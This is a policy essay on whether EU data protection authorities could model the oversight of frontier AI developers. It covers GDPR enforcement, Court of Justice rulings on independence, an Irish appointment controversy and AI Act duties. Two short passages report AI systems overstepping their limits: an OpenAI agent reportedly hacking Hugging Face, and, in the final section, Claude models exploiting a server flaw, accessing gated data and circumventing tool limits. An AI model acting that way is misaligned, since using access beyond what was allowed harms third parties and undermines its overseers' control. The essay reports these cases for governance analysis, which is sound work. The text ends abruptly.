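# Data protection authorities as a model for overseeing frontier AI developers

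## What a data protection authority is and three ways it could serve as a model

A data protection authority is the public body that enforces data protection law in an EU country. It can inspect companies, order them to stop a practice, and fine them. The law requires it to make decisions free of outside influence, including the government's. The largest online companies have dealt with these authorities for years. Would the same design suit a public body with the power to audit the developers of the most capable AI models and enforce duties on them?

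### The GDPR and the bodies that enforce it

The authorities enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It governs what companies and public bodies do with personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. An organisation needs a legal ground for using such data, such as consent or a contract with the person. It must tell people what it is doing with their data, take no more than it needs, and let them see, correct and sometimes delete what it holds. These rules cover everyday matters such as workplace discipline. One case in the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) began when an employee of the Irish Prison Service objected to its use of security-camera footage in a disciplinary matter. The prison service could not show why it had needed the footage, and the authority reprimanded it.

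Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises most of the large US technology firms in the EU, but most of its work is on small matters. In 2025 it received 16,160 new cases, including requests for advice, and 3,385 of them went on to formal complaint handling. The most common complaint was that an organisation had not properly answered someone's request to see their own data. Organisations must also report data breaches to the DPC. It received 6,521 reports, half of them about correspondence sent to the wrong recipient. Its staff made 13 site visits to organisations that had ignored the DPC or a complainant, including restaurants, a doctor's surgery and a solicitor's office. They also commented on more than 77 pieces of draft Irish legislation and wrote guidance for schools and sports bodies.

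In the same year the DPC concluded four large inquiries, which are formal investigations that can end in a finding of breach, an order or a fine. One ended with a €530 million fine for TikTok over transfers of European users' data to China, along with orders to correct the practice. The DPC's other fines that year totaled €773,000. Only the long cases against very large companies resemble oversight of AI developers, and they are a handful of cases in an office that mostly helps individuals.

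Ireland handled TikTok's case because a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with its lead authority, the one in the country where it has its main EU establishment. The national authorities meet in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). According to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), a guide for non-specialists, the Board consists of the head of one authority from each member state and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. The Board issues guidelines and opinions on what the GDPR means. When authorities cannot agree on a cross-border case, it settles the dispute with a binding decision, though it adopted none in 2025.

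The EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the corrective powers that all the authorities share. They can warn an organisation about something it plans to do, reprimand it for something it has done, order it to comply, limit or ban a use of data, and impose a fine. They use these powers very unevenly. In 2025 the authorities issued 2,161 fines, worth about €1.15 billion in total. France and Ireland issued 88 of them, which made up nearly nine-tenths of that amount, while Slovakia issued 542 that came to less than half a million euros.

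### What an overseer of frontier AI would have to find out

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, uses the broader term "general-purpose AI models" and places extra duties on the providers of those that pose "systemic risk". A proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, would regulate large developers rather than particular models or uses. A data protection authority works in a fairly similar way, since it supervises organisations whatever they sell.

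The harms from frontier AI are different. The European Commission's list of systemic risks, reported in ChinaTechNews' *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026), covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, violations of fundamental rights, humans losing control of a model, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Some of these harms have already occurred. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that an OpenAI agent, a model that acts through software tools, had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was days before the Commission gained the power to demand access to frontier models.

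People can usually tell when a company has refused to hand over their data, and much of a data protection authority's work starts with their complaints. Nobody would have cause to complain about an AI model that could help build a weapon until someone had used it, so an AI oversight body would have to investigate without waiting for complaints. It would need to know what a model can do before the public gets it, whether the developer's safeguards work, and what has already gone wrong inside the company. To act on its findings, it would need the power to hold back a release, and perhaps to halt a training run or the company's own use of a model.

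Published proposals differ in how far they go. ARI (2026), an American campaign group, wants federal minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks, independent assurance that developers meet them, and federal visibility into development itself. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on frontier regulation, went further. It raised the possibility that developers should submit a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, before they deploy it, and that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. The reasoning in GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* helps explain why a government might want regulators so close. Companies know more about the technology than governments do, and many of the gravest risks are still speculative, so a government needs some way to monitor developers before it knows what to forbid.

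*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts eleven jurisdictions with an AI safety institute or an equivalent body that evaluates models. None of the eleven gives that body a legal duty to monitor breaches of AI prohibitions. Where an independent monitor exists, it is a court, a police force or another institution that already had a different purpose. Part of the appeal of a data protection authority is that the same institution investigates and can issue orders.

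### Applying data law to AI developers

There are three proposals for using data protection authorities to oversee AI, and evidence for one is often little help in judging the others. The most modest is for the authorities to apply the GDPR to AI developers as they would to anyone else. This needs no new law, because developers train models on material full of personal data.

The authorities themselves hold this view and act on it. They were regulating AI under data protection law before the AI Act was final, as the European Data Protection Supervisor told members of the European Parliament in March 2026 (Wiewiórowski, 2026, *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*). In 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into the social network X over its use of European users' data to train generative AI. The EDPB widened its ChatGPT taskforce to cover generative AI so that authorities could share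 information about their investigations.

How far this can go depends on subject matter. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), which draws on supervision work from 2021 to 2025, groups its observations on AI technologies under six headings: transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children, and automated decision-making. These overlap little with the European Commission's list of systemic risks. Fundamental rights figure in both, and some forms of manipulation might. But an authority that enforces only the GDPR has no obvious ground for asking whether a model would be useful to someone making a pathogen, because that question is not about personal data.

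### Giving the authorities AI law to enforce

A more ambitious proposal is to have data protection authorities enforce the AI Act as well. The Act itself does this for AI systems that EU institutions use, by making the European Data Protection Supervisor the market surveillance authority for them. Market surveillance authorities enforce the Act's rules on AI systems, such as a tool for sorting job applicants, but not its rules on the general-purpose models that such tools may run on.

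Wiewiórowski recalled that many early commentators read that choice as a hint to national governments about how to organise their own oversight. Governments generally chose differently. Ireland, for example, split the work among 15 bodies (The Irish Times, 2026). Several governments did give their data protection authority a share. Wiewiórowski attributed governments' choices mainly to the scope of "the market" that the Act covers. The Act leaves them less choice over certain high-risk systems in areas such as border management and justice, for which they must appoint their data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions.

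Joanna Mazur of the University of Warsaw supports the proposal. She wrote in *What should be the role of DPAs* that the authorities are "well-suited" to overseeing high-risk AI systems, and most of them have already enforced data protection rules in cases about automated decisions. Her argument is reasonable for systems that decide who gets a job or a loan. But the Supervisor's experience suggests that an authority needs to develop new capacity for the wider role. The office set up an AI unit that is organisationally independent of its data protection work, and it is running a pilot partly to learn whether it has the technical and human capabilities to offer a proper sandbox, a supervised setting for testing AI systems.

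A larger difficulty for frontier developers is that the proposal mostly concerns AI systems, while general-purpose models fall mainly to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. Even if every government in the EU made its data protection authority the enforcer for AI systems, the AI Office would still be the main overseer of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Mazur (2026), in *The role of data protection authorities in the enforcement regime*, found nothing in the Act that directly ensures that the AI Office and the data protection authorities tell each other when they open a case about such models, and proposed a mandatory notification procedure. The EDPB has no part in enforcing the Act, as Wiewiórowski stressed.

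### Copying the design in a new body

The remaining proposal would leave the existing authorities in place and create a new body modelled on them. Few authors argue for this explicitly. Zenner and Koomen (2026), an adviser in the European Parliament and a technology analyst, come closest in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*. They would convert an EU agency that now runs health and digital funding programmes into a Digital Enforcement Agency during the EU's 2028–2034 budget period. The agency would enforce EU law against the largest platforms and the providers of general-purpose models, with "autonomous powers similar to national data protection authorities". It could request information, carry out inspections, summon and interview people, and audit compliance.

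Zenner and Koomen borrow only part of the data protection model. In effect, they want an agency with the authorities' investigative powers but without the dependence on national offices that now comes with them. They model the agency's executive board and joint supervisory teams on those of the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority. The European Commission would still decide which models trigger the duties on systemic risk. They also sharply criticize the data protection authorities' record, noting that German authorities issued 416 fines in 2024 while those in each of a dozen other countries issued fewer than ten. Because GDPR cases have dragged on for years, they would write deadlines for every stage of a case into the agency's founding law and let it step into cross-border GDPR cases where the lead authority had demonstrably failed.

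*The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, supports an independent agency to enforce the EU's law on online platforms but opposes moving AI enforcement to one for now, because the AI rules are too unsettled. Legislators added the provisions on general-purpose models only after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the European Commission proposed amending the AI Act in November 2025, before all of it applied. Bruegel argues that while the rules keep changing, the Commission needs the enforcers' expertise close at hand to redraft them. This objection weakens as the law settles, and it does not concern data protection, since the agencies Bruegel takes as templates are financial supervisors.

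Others who want a dedicated regulator also do not model it on data protection authorities. GovAI cites aviation, nuclear power, food and drug safety, and environmental protection as precedents. ControlAI, a campaign group, would turn national AI safety institutes into independent regulators that license developers. A British research group wants a regulator that can compel access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*. Even *Foundations for the Future* (2021), which argued early for an independent EU agency for AI with investigative powers, compared the agency to inspectors general.

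These choices probably reflect, in part, when each regulator acts. An aircraft maker needs a certificate before its plane carries passengers, whereas a company can generally launch a product without a licence from a data protection authority, which mostly acts afterwards. People who believe the worst AI harms would be irreversible will prefer the aviation model. Those who think the risks are too uncertain for licensing have more reason to look at data protection, where a firm may proceed but must justify its conduct if the authority asks.

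A new body need not take the whole design or none of it. The consumer organisation BEUC and its co-signatories want a single feature, independence, for the national bodies that enforce the AI Act; their letter is the subject of CAIDP Europe's *Call for independent national market surveillance authorities under the AI Act*. The design has seven features that a new body could adopt or leave out:

- independence, both from the government and from the companies under supervision
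- legal duties clear enough that an overseer can show when a company has broken them
- powers to investigate and audit, with access to a company's records, systems and staff
- corrective orders, which are binding instructions to change, limit or stop a practice
- fines, including what becomes of them when companies go to court
- jurisdiction, or which country's authority takes charge of a company that operates in many
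- capacity, meaning the staff and money an authority has and the time its cases take

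## Independence from government and from the companies supervised

The legal term for a data protection authority's freedom from outside influence is "complete independence". The 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR introduced the phrase but did not define it. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, defined it in three judgments between 2010 and 2014, which ruled out indirect influence as well as direct instructions.

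Complete independence requires that nobody be in a position to put pressure on the authority. Three weaker conditions resemble it. An authority is impartial if it treats everyone it deals with fairly, which it might do even if it answers to a minister. It has operational autonomy if nobody instructs it in individual cases, even if its staff belong to a ministry that pays and promotes them. It is independent of industry if the companies it supervises have no power over it. An authority could meet all three conditions and still lack complete independence, for example because a minister could remove its head early.

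### What the GDPR requires

Articles 52 to 54 of the GDPR, reproduced in *Chapter VI* by Luxembourg's authority, the CNPD, turn the principle into fairly specific rules. Under Article 52, the members who lead an authority may "neither seek nor take instructions from anybody". They may not hold an incompatible job, paid or unpaid, while in office. The government must provide enough staff, money and premises, but the authority chooses its own staff, who take direction only from its members. The authority has its own public annual budget, which may be part of the state budget. The state may control the authority's finances only if doing so does not affect its independence.

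Articles 53 and 54 of the GDPR set rules for the authorities' members. A parliament, a government, a head of state or an independent body may appoint them, through a transparent procedure. They must have the necessary skills and experience, particularly in data protection. Terms last at least four years, apart from some of the first appointments under the GDPR, and each country decides whether members can serve again. A country may dismiss a member only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job. National law must also specify which jobs and benefits are prohibited during and after a member's term. Members and staff have a duty of secrecy that continues after they leave.

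These articles restrict the removal of members much more than their appointment. A government may pick the members itself, and none of the three articles restricts where a member worked before.

### Why the Court rejected government oversight

The first of the three judgments, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Germany* (2010), concerned Germany's system of data protection supervision, which Germany considered tried and tested. Commissioners who answered only to their parliaments supervised public bodies' use of data. Supervision of private companies varied between the German states (Länder), but all of them put the supervisor under some form of state oversight. The European Commission argued that this oversight breached the directive.

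Germany replied that the directive required independence from the companies. Oversight by a state government was not an outside influence at all, in its view, because the overseer and the supervisor belonged to the same administration. The Court of Justice answered first from the wording. A public body is independent if it can act freely, without instructions or pressure, and the word "complete" would add nothing if only pressure from companies counted. The rest of the argument runs roughly as follows:

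1. An authority has to strike a fair balance between the right to private life and the free movement of personal data, so it must be objective and impartial.
2. Government oversight, whatever form it takes, makes it possible for the government to influence the authority's decisions, or to cancel and replace them.
3. The government may have its own interest in a case about a private company. It may be the company's partner or customer. It may want to use the company's databases for taxation or policing. It may also want to protect a company that matters to the regional economy.
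4. An authority that knows how the government tends to rule may start deciding that way in advance, which the Court called "prior compliance". Even if it does not, people may suspect it of partiality, and a guardian of a fundamental right has to be above suspicion.
5. The mere risk of political influence is therefore enough to breach the requirement.

The Court accepted that Germany wanted only to make sure that the supervisors followed the law. Critics found it hardest to accept that the Court asked for no evidence that any government had interfered in a case. The Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, had concluded that the Commission needed to show that the oversight actually hindered the supervisors and had not done so. *The Independence Illusion* (2010), a comment from the British technology law society SCL, agreed with the Advocate General and argued that some supervision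 of this kind is necessary in a democracy.

The Court's decision not to require proof of interference is defensible. Peers (2014), a specialist in EU law, glossed "prior compliance" as self-censorship, which rarely leaves evidence. If an authority quietly drops a case because it expects the minister to object, there is no instruction for anyone to find. A rule that required proof would catch ministers who leave evidence but miss self-censorship, which may be the more common problem, though nobody in the case showed how often it happens. However, the Court's approach also forbids oversight that would have done no harm.

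### The accountability objection

Germany's best argument was that an authority nobody can instruct is not accountable to voters. A data protection authority can intervene against citizens and companies. In a parliamentary system, an official with that kind of power normally takes instructions from a minister, who answers to a parliament chosen by voters. If nobody can instruct the authority, people affected by a bad decision have no politician to hold responsible.

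The Court of Justice agreed that democracy is a principle of EU law and that a complete lack of parliamentary influence would be "inconceivable". But it noted that independent public bodies already existed, including in Germany, and it described other ways to hold them to account. Parliament or the government can appoint an authority's leaders, the legislature defines its powers and can require it to report, and the courts can review what it does.

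This answer works well for decisions that break the law, but less well for those that are lawful and unwise, since no minister can reverse them and parliament can respond only by changing the law. It also makes appointments more important, because choosing the authority's leaders is the main influence ministers have left once they cannot give instructions. A government that wanted a lenient authority would have good reason to appoint lenient leaders.

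### Staff, information and early removal

By law, the six members of Austria's data protection authority took no instructions from anyone. But the member who ran its daily business was a federal official, and in practice had always come from the Federal Chancellery, the head of government's department. The office staff were also Chancellery officials, and the Chancellor had a right to be informed at any time about every aspect of the authority's work. In *Commission v Austria* (2012), before the Court of Justice of the European Union, Austria argued that the directive required only freedom from instructions.

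The Court held that such freedom was essential but not sufficient. The managing member was a civil servant whose superior assessed their work and could encourage their promotion, which might make them reluctant to displease the government. The other members had jobs elsewhere and relied heavily on staff who belonged to the Chancellery, which the authority was supposed to supervise. The Court also objected to the Chancellor's right to information because it was unconditional and covered everything. Austria had defended the right as a link between the authority and parliament.

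The ruling did, however, allow an authority under the old directive to go without a separate budget and come under a ministry for budgetary purposes, as long as this did not compromise its independence. The GDPR later required a separate budget.

Hungary had gone further than either Germany or Austria. In 2008 its parliament elected András Jóri as data protection commissioner for a six-year term. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal*, he had conducted high-profile investigations into the government's own data practices before a 2011 law abolished his office. A new authority with a new head took over. Hungary argued that it had merely changed the institution, and that the directive protected the work of supervision but gave no individual a right to stay in the job.

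In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a country may redesign its data protection authority but must let the person in office finish the term or leave under the safeguards that already applied. The Court reasoned that if a government could remove a supervisor early, the threat would hang over the whole term and encourage the supervisor to comply with the government's wishes in advance. It also noted that Hungary's old and new authorities had essentially the same tasks.

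Hungary argued that if fear of dismissal can make a supervisor compliant, so can the hope of a second term or another public post. This argument deserved more attention, but the Court's findings did not address it directly. The GDPR still lets each country decide whether members of its authority can be reappointed. A single long term without reappointment would remove the hope of a second term, but not the hope of another post.

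These judgments changed the law more than they helped the people involved. The Austrian case began with a complaint that a data protection association made in October 2003 (EDRi, *EC refers Austria to ECJ for lack of independence of DPA*), nine years before the ruling. Jóri won in April 2014, the year his term would have ended anyway. But later critics can cite the case law, as the EDPB (2022) did when it warned that Belgian plans to cut short the terms of some members of the country's authority, and to add new grounds for dismissal, might be unlawful.

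### What the authorities' staff report

Between June 2022 and June 2023, FRA, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, interviewed 70 people from the data protection authorities of all 27 member states, usually including the head. Most said their authority operated independently of government, parliament and other public bodies. Most also did not see reporting to parliament or undergoing audits as a threat to that independence. They mentioned political pressure less often than staff had in FRA's earlier research, particularly during the COVID-19 pandemic.

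The interviews were confidential, which should have encouraged frankness, but FRA did not check what people told it. The heads of authorities also have a reason to describe their institutions as independent, and people who censor themselves may not see it as self-censorship. The findings are better evidence of how governments could exert influence than of how often they do.

In most countries, a data protection authority has to submit its budget request to a ministry, often the justice ministry, which may be able to reduce the total even if it does not decide how the authority spends it. In one country, that ministry also ran large databases of sensitive personal data. A few interviewees said that if the authority never investigated the ministry on its own initiative, this could look like a conflict of interest, whether or not it was one. FRA recommended that governments consider giving the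 authority a separate budget line and leave it free to set its own priorities.

Smaller problems concerned the authorities' leaders. Staff of one authority were worried because the justice ministry had to approve their director's leave, promotions and business trips. One interviewee imagined the ministry refusing to let the director travel to an EDPB meeting after the authority had ruled against the ministry. In another case, the head of the authority could not answer questions in parliament about its work because that was the minister's job. Interviewees from one country called the selection of their leaders highly "politicised", but FRA did not find that complaints about the openness of appointments were common across the EU.

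FRA also heard about ties to industry. Staff at eight or more authorities said that technology specialists tended to leave for better-paid private jobs once the authority had trained them. One interviewee found it hard to recruit any data protection specialist "without any links with some stakeholders in the field". The three judgments offer little help with such ties, because all of them were about governments.

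### A former Meta lobbyist at the Irish authority

The Irish government's appointment of Niamh Sweeney as the DPC's third commissioner in 2025 tested the regulator's independence from both government and the companies it supervises. The Department of Justice's *Minister Jim O'Callaghan announces appointment of a third Commissioner for Data Protection* (2025) said her five-year term would begin on 13 October. Sweeney had lobbied for Facebook in Ireland and later for WhatsApp, both owned by Meta, and had then worked for the payments company Stripe. The announcement mentioned WhatsApp but not Facebook or Stripe. According to the Irish Examiner's *'Outrage' as former tech giant lobbyist appointed to Data Protection Commission*, Meta has been one of the DPC's main opponents in court for much of the past 15 years.

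The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, complained to the European Commission that the selection process had lacked safeguards against conflicts of interest and political interference. It also argued that technology companies might conclude from the choice that they could act with impunity. The Irish Examiner reported that the interview panel included a lawyer who had previously worked for large technology interests, and that another candidate had made an official complaint about this. The ICCL also objected that the panel had no technical experts, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ICCL complains to EU about DPC appointment* (2025). In EDRi's *Concerns Regarding the Independence of the Irish Data Protection Commission* (2025), a letter to the European commissioner for justice, civil society groups said that any non-disclosure agreement with a company that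 the DPC regulates would make the risk worse.

The Irish Department of Justice said it was fully satisfied with the process. The European Commission said it was "not empowered to take action with respect to those appointments", as RTÉ reported in *European Commission has 'no powers' to intervene in Sweeney appointment*. Johnny Ryan of the ICCL said this was wrong because the Commission had already acted against Belgium over its data protection authority and against Poland over its judges. In November the ICCL announced that the Commission was asking Ireland for more information, but the ICCL had misread a letter about a different complaint. RTÉ corrected the story in *ICCL accepts error over letter from European Commission*.

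Sweeney answered the criticism at a conference in Washington, according to *New Irish Data Protection Commissioner Niamh Sweeney addresses scrutiny over her appointment* (Bracy, 2026). She called some scrutiny appropriate and noted that Irish law on ethics, lobbying and official secrets applied to her. On her first day, she and the other two commissioners had agreed that she would take no part in decisions about Meta or Stripe and related matters that arose while she worked there (2015 to 2021 for Meta and 2021 to 2022 for Stripe). She also argued that her background was useful and that regulators should hire more people like her.

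Whether the recusal goes far enough depends on how the DPC interprets it. As Sweeney described it, she seems free to help decide a case about Meta's conduct in 2025. That would be defensible if the only worry were that she might judge her own past work, but it does less to reassure people who suspect that a former lobbyist will sympathize with the company's views. The DPC has three commissioners, so it could presumably still decide cases under a broader recusal rule.

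The objections concerned Sweeney's appointment rather than any decision Sweeney had made as a commissioner, so they are not evidence of bias. Knowledge of an industry can make a regulator harder to fool, and a former employee is not always a friend of the company. The Irish Times' *Former Twitter executive to become State's next online safety commissioner* (2026) reported on another such appointment in Ireland, that of Sinéad McSweeney, who had settled a court action against Twitter in 2022.

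Still, the case shows where the legal protection is weak. The GDPR allows a government to appoint commissioners, and the Court explicitly accepted this in the German case. The Court also said that authorities must be above suspicion of partiality, but in its three cases the suspicion came from ties to the state. Those judgments do not settle whether a past job with a supervised company is enough to raise that suspicion.

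The Irish government also has an interest of the kind that worried the Court. In its official programme, it promises to invest in making Ireland a "regulatory hub" for companies that operate across the EU. Simon McGarr, an Irish solicitor quoted by RTÉ, said that others in Europe believe Ireland has regulated technology companies too lightly because they matter so much to its economy. The appointment did little to weaken this belief, which could be unfair.

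### Whether the argument holds for frontier AI

The Court's point about interested governments applies at least as strongly to frontier AI. Governments buy the models for their offices and armed forces, compete for developers' investment, and often see the technology as a source of advantage over rival countries. Such a government may want a developer to move faster when an overseer has found a reason to slow it down. It may also be reluctant to let an overseer publish flaws in a model its own agencies depend on.

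Supervising AI systems already raises the problem of independence from government. Ireland's Department of Justice said that the Data Protection Commission (DPC) would become a market surveillance authority for certain high-risk AI systems from 2026, including some used in law enforcement. The state uses those law enforcement systems, so an overseer inside the justice ministry would be checking other parts of its own government.

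Independence can protect developers too. In the German case, the Court of Justice said that independence was meant to protect the people and organisations affected by an authority's decisions, not to give the authority a privilege. A government might use safety powers to punish a company for criticising it, or to favour a competitor. Developers would have reason to want an overseer that ministers could not direct, especially after the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models in June 2026, as Lawfare recounted that October.

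The Court's reply to the accountability objection is less convincing for an AI oversight body. A data protection authority weighs privacy against the free movement of data, and judges can review the result in a fairly ordinary way. An AI oversight body might have to decide whether to stop a training run while a rival country continues with its own. That is partly a question of national strategy, and voters could reasonably expect someone they can remove from office to answer for it. Much of the evidence might also be secret. The Court relied on public reports and on scrutiny by courts and parliaments, but the reports would then contain less, and courts and parliaments would find it harder to judge whether the body had acted sensibly.

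To find out whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, an overseer may need classified knowledge and staff with security clearance. If the government grants the clearances, it can in effect veto the body's choice of staff. If it can also withdraw a member's clearance, it may be able to end that member's useful work early without a formal dismissal, much as Hungary removed its commissioner by abolishing his office. A law that copied Articles 52 to 54 would not prevent either of these unless it added a safeguard, such as an appeal to a judge when the government refuses or withdraws a clearance.

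The case law would probably allow a regulator and ministers to exchange some information. In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice rejected an unlimited right to information. A duty to tell the government when a test reveals a specific danger to national security would be far narrower, though the Court has not ruled on such a duty. Ministers could not give the regulator orders, however, because complete independence rules that out.

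A new AI body could have sole authority to decide what its tests show and whether a developer has broken its duties, since these are the judgments that a government with a stake in the outcome would most want to influence. A minister could have a separate power to override the body on national security grounds, in writing and with notice to parliament. The body would not be completely independent, but the minister would have to take responsibility for the decision publicly, or before a parliamentary committee if the reasons were secret.

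EU law does not require legislators to go even this far for general-purpose models. For personal data, the EU's treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights require control by an independent authority, as the Court of Justice noted in the Austrian case, so an ordinary law cannot remove that requirement. The treaties contain no equivalent for AI, so legislators who made an AI body independent by ordinary law could later weaken its independence in the same way. The European Commission argued for the broad reading of independence in all three cases, yet the AI Office is part of the Commission.

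Ties to industry may be harder to manage in AI oversight than in data protection. Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for one of the few companies that train them, and may hold shares in it. Recusal from Meta cases disrupts the DPC relatively little, because most of its work doesn't involve Meta. In a body that supervised only five or six developers, a member who stood aside from every case about a former employer could miss a large part of the job. A waiting period between working for a developer and joining the body would reduce the problem, as would requiring new members to sell their shares, but both would also reduce the already small number of candidates.

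## The legal duties an overseer would enforce

An independent overseer still needs legal duties to enforce. An auditor who finds weak safeguards at a developer can only recommend better ones, unless the law already required them. A fine needs a legal basis too, because the company can appeal, and a court will ask which rule it broke. Duties also affect what an overseer examines. If the law requires a written risk assessment, inspectors will check that one exists, but they may never learn whether the product is dangerous.

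### How the GDPR builds its duties

Article 5 of the GDPR sets out broad principles without prescribing how to meet them. Organisations must be open with people, collect no more data than they need for stated purposes, and keep it accurate and secure. The Data Protection Commission calls the GDPR a "principled piece of legislation" that lets organisations devise their own procedures if they respect the basics. The same law can therefore cover both a dentist and Google, and legislators did not have to foresee chatbots when they adopted it in 2016.

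Article 5 of the GDPR makes an organisation responsible for showing that it complies, because principles this broad would be hard to enforce if the authority had to prove every breach from scratch. The Irish Prison Service received its reprimand over camera footage because it failed to show that it had complied. This rule probably matters most when a company understands its systems far better than the regulator does, as frontier AI developers do.

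Other articles impose duties at particular moments. Under Article 35, a company must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way likely to create a high risk for people, especially with new technology. The company must describe the planned use, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards. It normally keeps the assessment, and has to consult the authority before going ahead only if the risk would stay high despite the safeguards. The authority then has eight weeks to give written advice, or up to fourteen in a complex case.

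Article 33 requires an organisation to notify its data protection authority of a personal data breach, which is a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or destruction of personal data, or lets an unauthorised person see it. The organisation must do this within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It can send what it knows at first and add details later. If the risk to people is high, it must tell them too.

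These two duties are much easier to check than the principles. An inspector can compare the date of an assessment with the date the project began, or the time a company discovered a breach with the time it reported the breach. Whether a company took "no more data than it needed" is a matter of judgement, so the company can dispute the inspector's conclusion.

### What data law asks of an AI developer

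Training a language model raises questions that the principles do not settle by themselves. In 2024, after Meta paused a plan to train AI on its European users' public posts, the DPC asked the EDPB how the GDPR applies to AI models. The Board replied that December with Opinion 28/2024. Arnal (2025), in *AI at Risk in the EU*, summarised its answers to the main questions:

- **Does a trained model contain personal data?** Authorities must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could use it to identify people in the training data, or extract their data by querying it. The answer may differ between a public model and one that only a company's employees can use.
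- **Can a developer train on people's data without their consent?** It can if it has a "legitimate interest", the training really needs the data, and people's own interests and rights do not outweigh the developer's. What people could reasonably have expected counts in the balance.
- **What if the developer broke the law during training?** Its later use of the model may then be unlawful as well, unless the model is anonymous.

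The last answer could be powerful because it links a fault in training to the right to deploy the model. But all three answers concern the people whose data went into the model, not what the model can do.

A case against Google has the same limit. In September 2024 the Data Protection Commission (2024) opened an inquiry into PaLM 2, a language model Google introduced in 2023. The DPC is examining whether Article 35 required Google to assess the impact on people in the EU before using their data to develop the model, and whether Google complied. The inquiry does not cover the model's safety, so a finding for or against Google would not show whether PaLM 2 was dangerous.

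The DPC does not appear to have published a decision by early December 2026, nearly 27 months after it opened the inquiry. Google had already begun replacing PaLM 2 with its Gemini models when the inquiry started, so a decision now would change little for PaLM 2, but it could set a precedent. If the DPC decides that training a large model on Europeans' data requires an impact assessment, developers will have to write one before training begins. The assessment would be about privacy, but it would impose a legal duty earlier in development than most safety proposals would have a regulator step in.

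### The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models

The AI Act's duties relate more closely to safety. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested a model, give useful information to companies that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training content. There are some exceptions for open-source models. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

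Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

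A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show that it complies in another adequate way. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a developer writes a framework that explains how it will measure systemic risks and how much risk it will accept. For each model, it analyses systemic risks such as weapons misuse and loss of control, decides whether they are acceptable, and normally sends the AI Office a report by the time the model goes on the market.

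Several of these duties have a fairly close relative in the GDPR:

| Subject | GDPR | AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Showing compliance | The organisation must be able to demonstrate that it follows the principles | The provider keeps technical documentation, and signatories also report to the AI Office on each model |
| Assessing risk in advance | Impact assessment before a high-risk use of personal data | Assessment of systemic risks before release and while the model is in use |
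| Security | Protect personal data | Protect the model and its hardware, including against theft of the model |
| Reporting | 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days after becoming aware of the model's involvement in a serious incident, depending on the harm |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | No counterpart | Model evaluations and adversarial testing |
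| Limits on acceptable risk | The principles, as authorities and courts interpret them | Limits that the developer sets in its own framework and must justify |

Experience with data protection helps least with testing for dangerous capabilities. An official can judge an impact assessment largely by reading it and asking questions, but a capability test is harder to judge on paper. If a model scores poorly on a test of hacking skills, it may lack the skills, or the testers may have given it poor tools and too little time. To tell the difference, an overseer needs people who can rerun the test or design a better one.

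The limits on acceptable risk are also a problem. Article 55 requires developers to mitigate systemic risks but does not specify how far, and the Code leaves each developer to propose its own limits. An overseer can check fairly easily whether a developer followed its framework. If the framework itself is too permissive, the overseer has to argue that it falls short of Article 55, with hardly any case law to support the argument. So a developer with a strict framework might be more likely to be found in breach than a competitor with a vague one.

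Legislators could set firmer limits, such as a ban on releasing any model that a given test shows can help users make biological weapons. Such a ban would be easier to enforce, but a better test might come out within months, and developers might learn to satisfy the old one without making their models safer. The GDPR combines a broad principle with a burden on the company to show that it complies. That seems a better starting point, provided that the overseer publishes its reasoning so that later cases can build on it. Developers would have to accept some uncertainty until enough cases had been decided.

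Data protection law will continue to apply to the same models. Mazur warns that an authority enforcing the GDPR and one enforcing the AI Act could reach inconsistent decisions. For example, testers may want to keep detailed records of users' conversations to look for misuse, while a data protection authority may want the company to delete them.

### What the false police tip would have triggered

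The actions of Anthropic's models were a hard test for both laws in 2026, although most of the events took place in the United States. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described how its Claude models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact".

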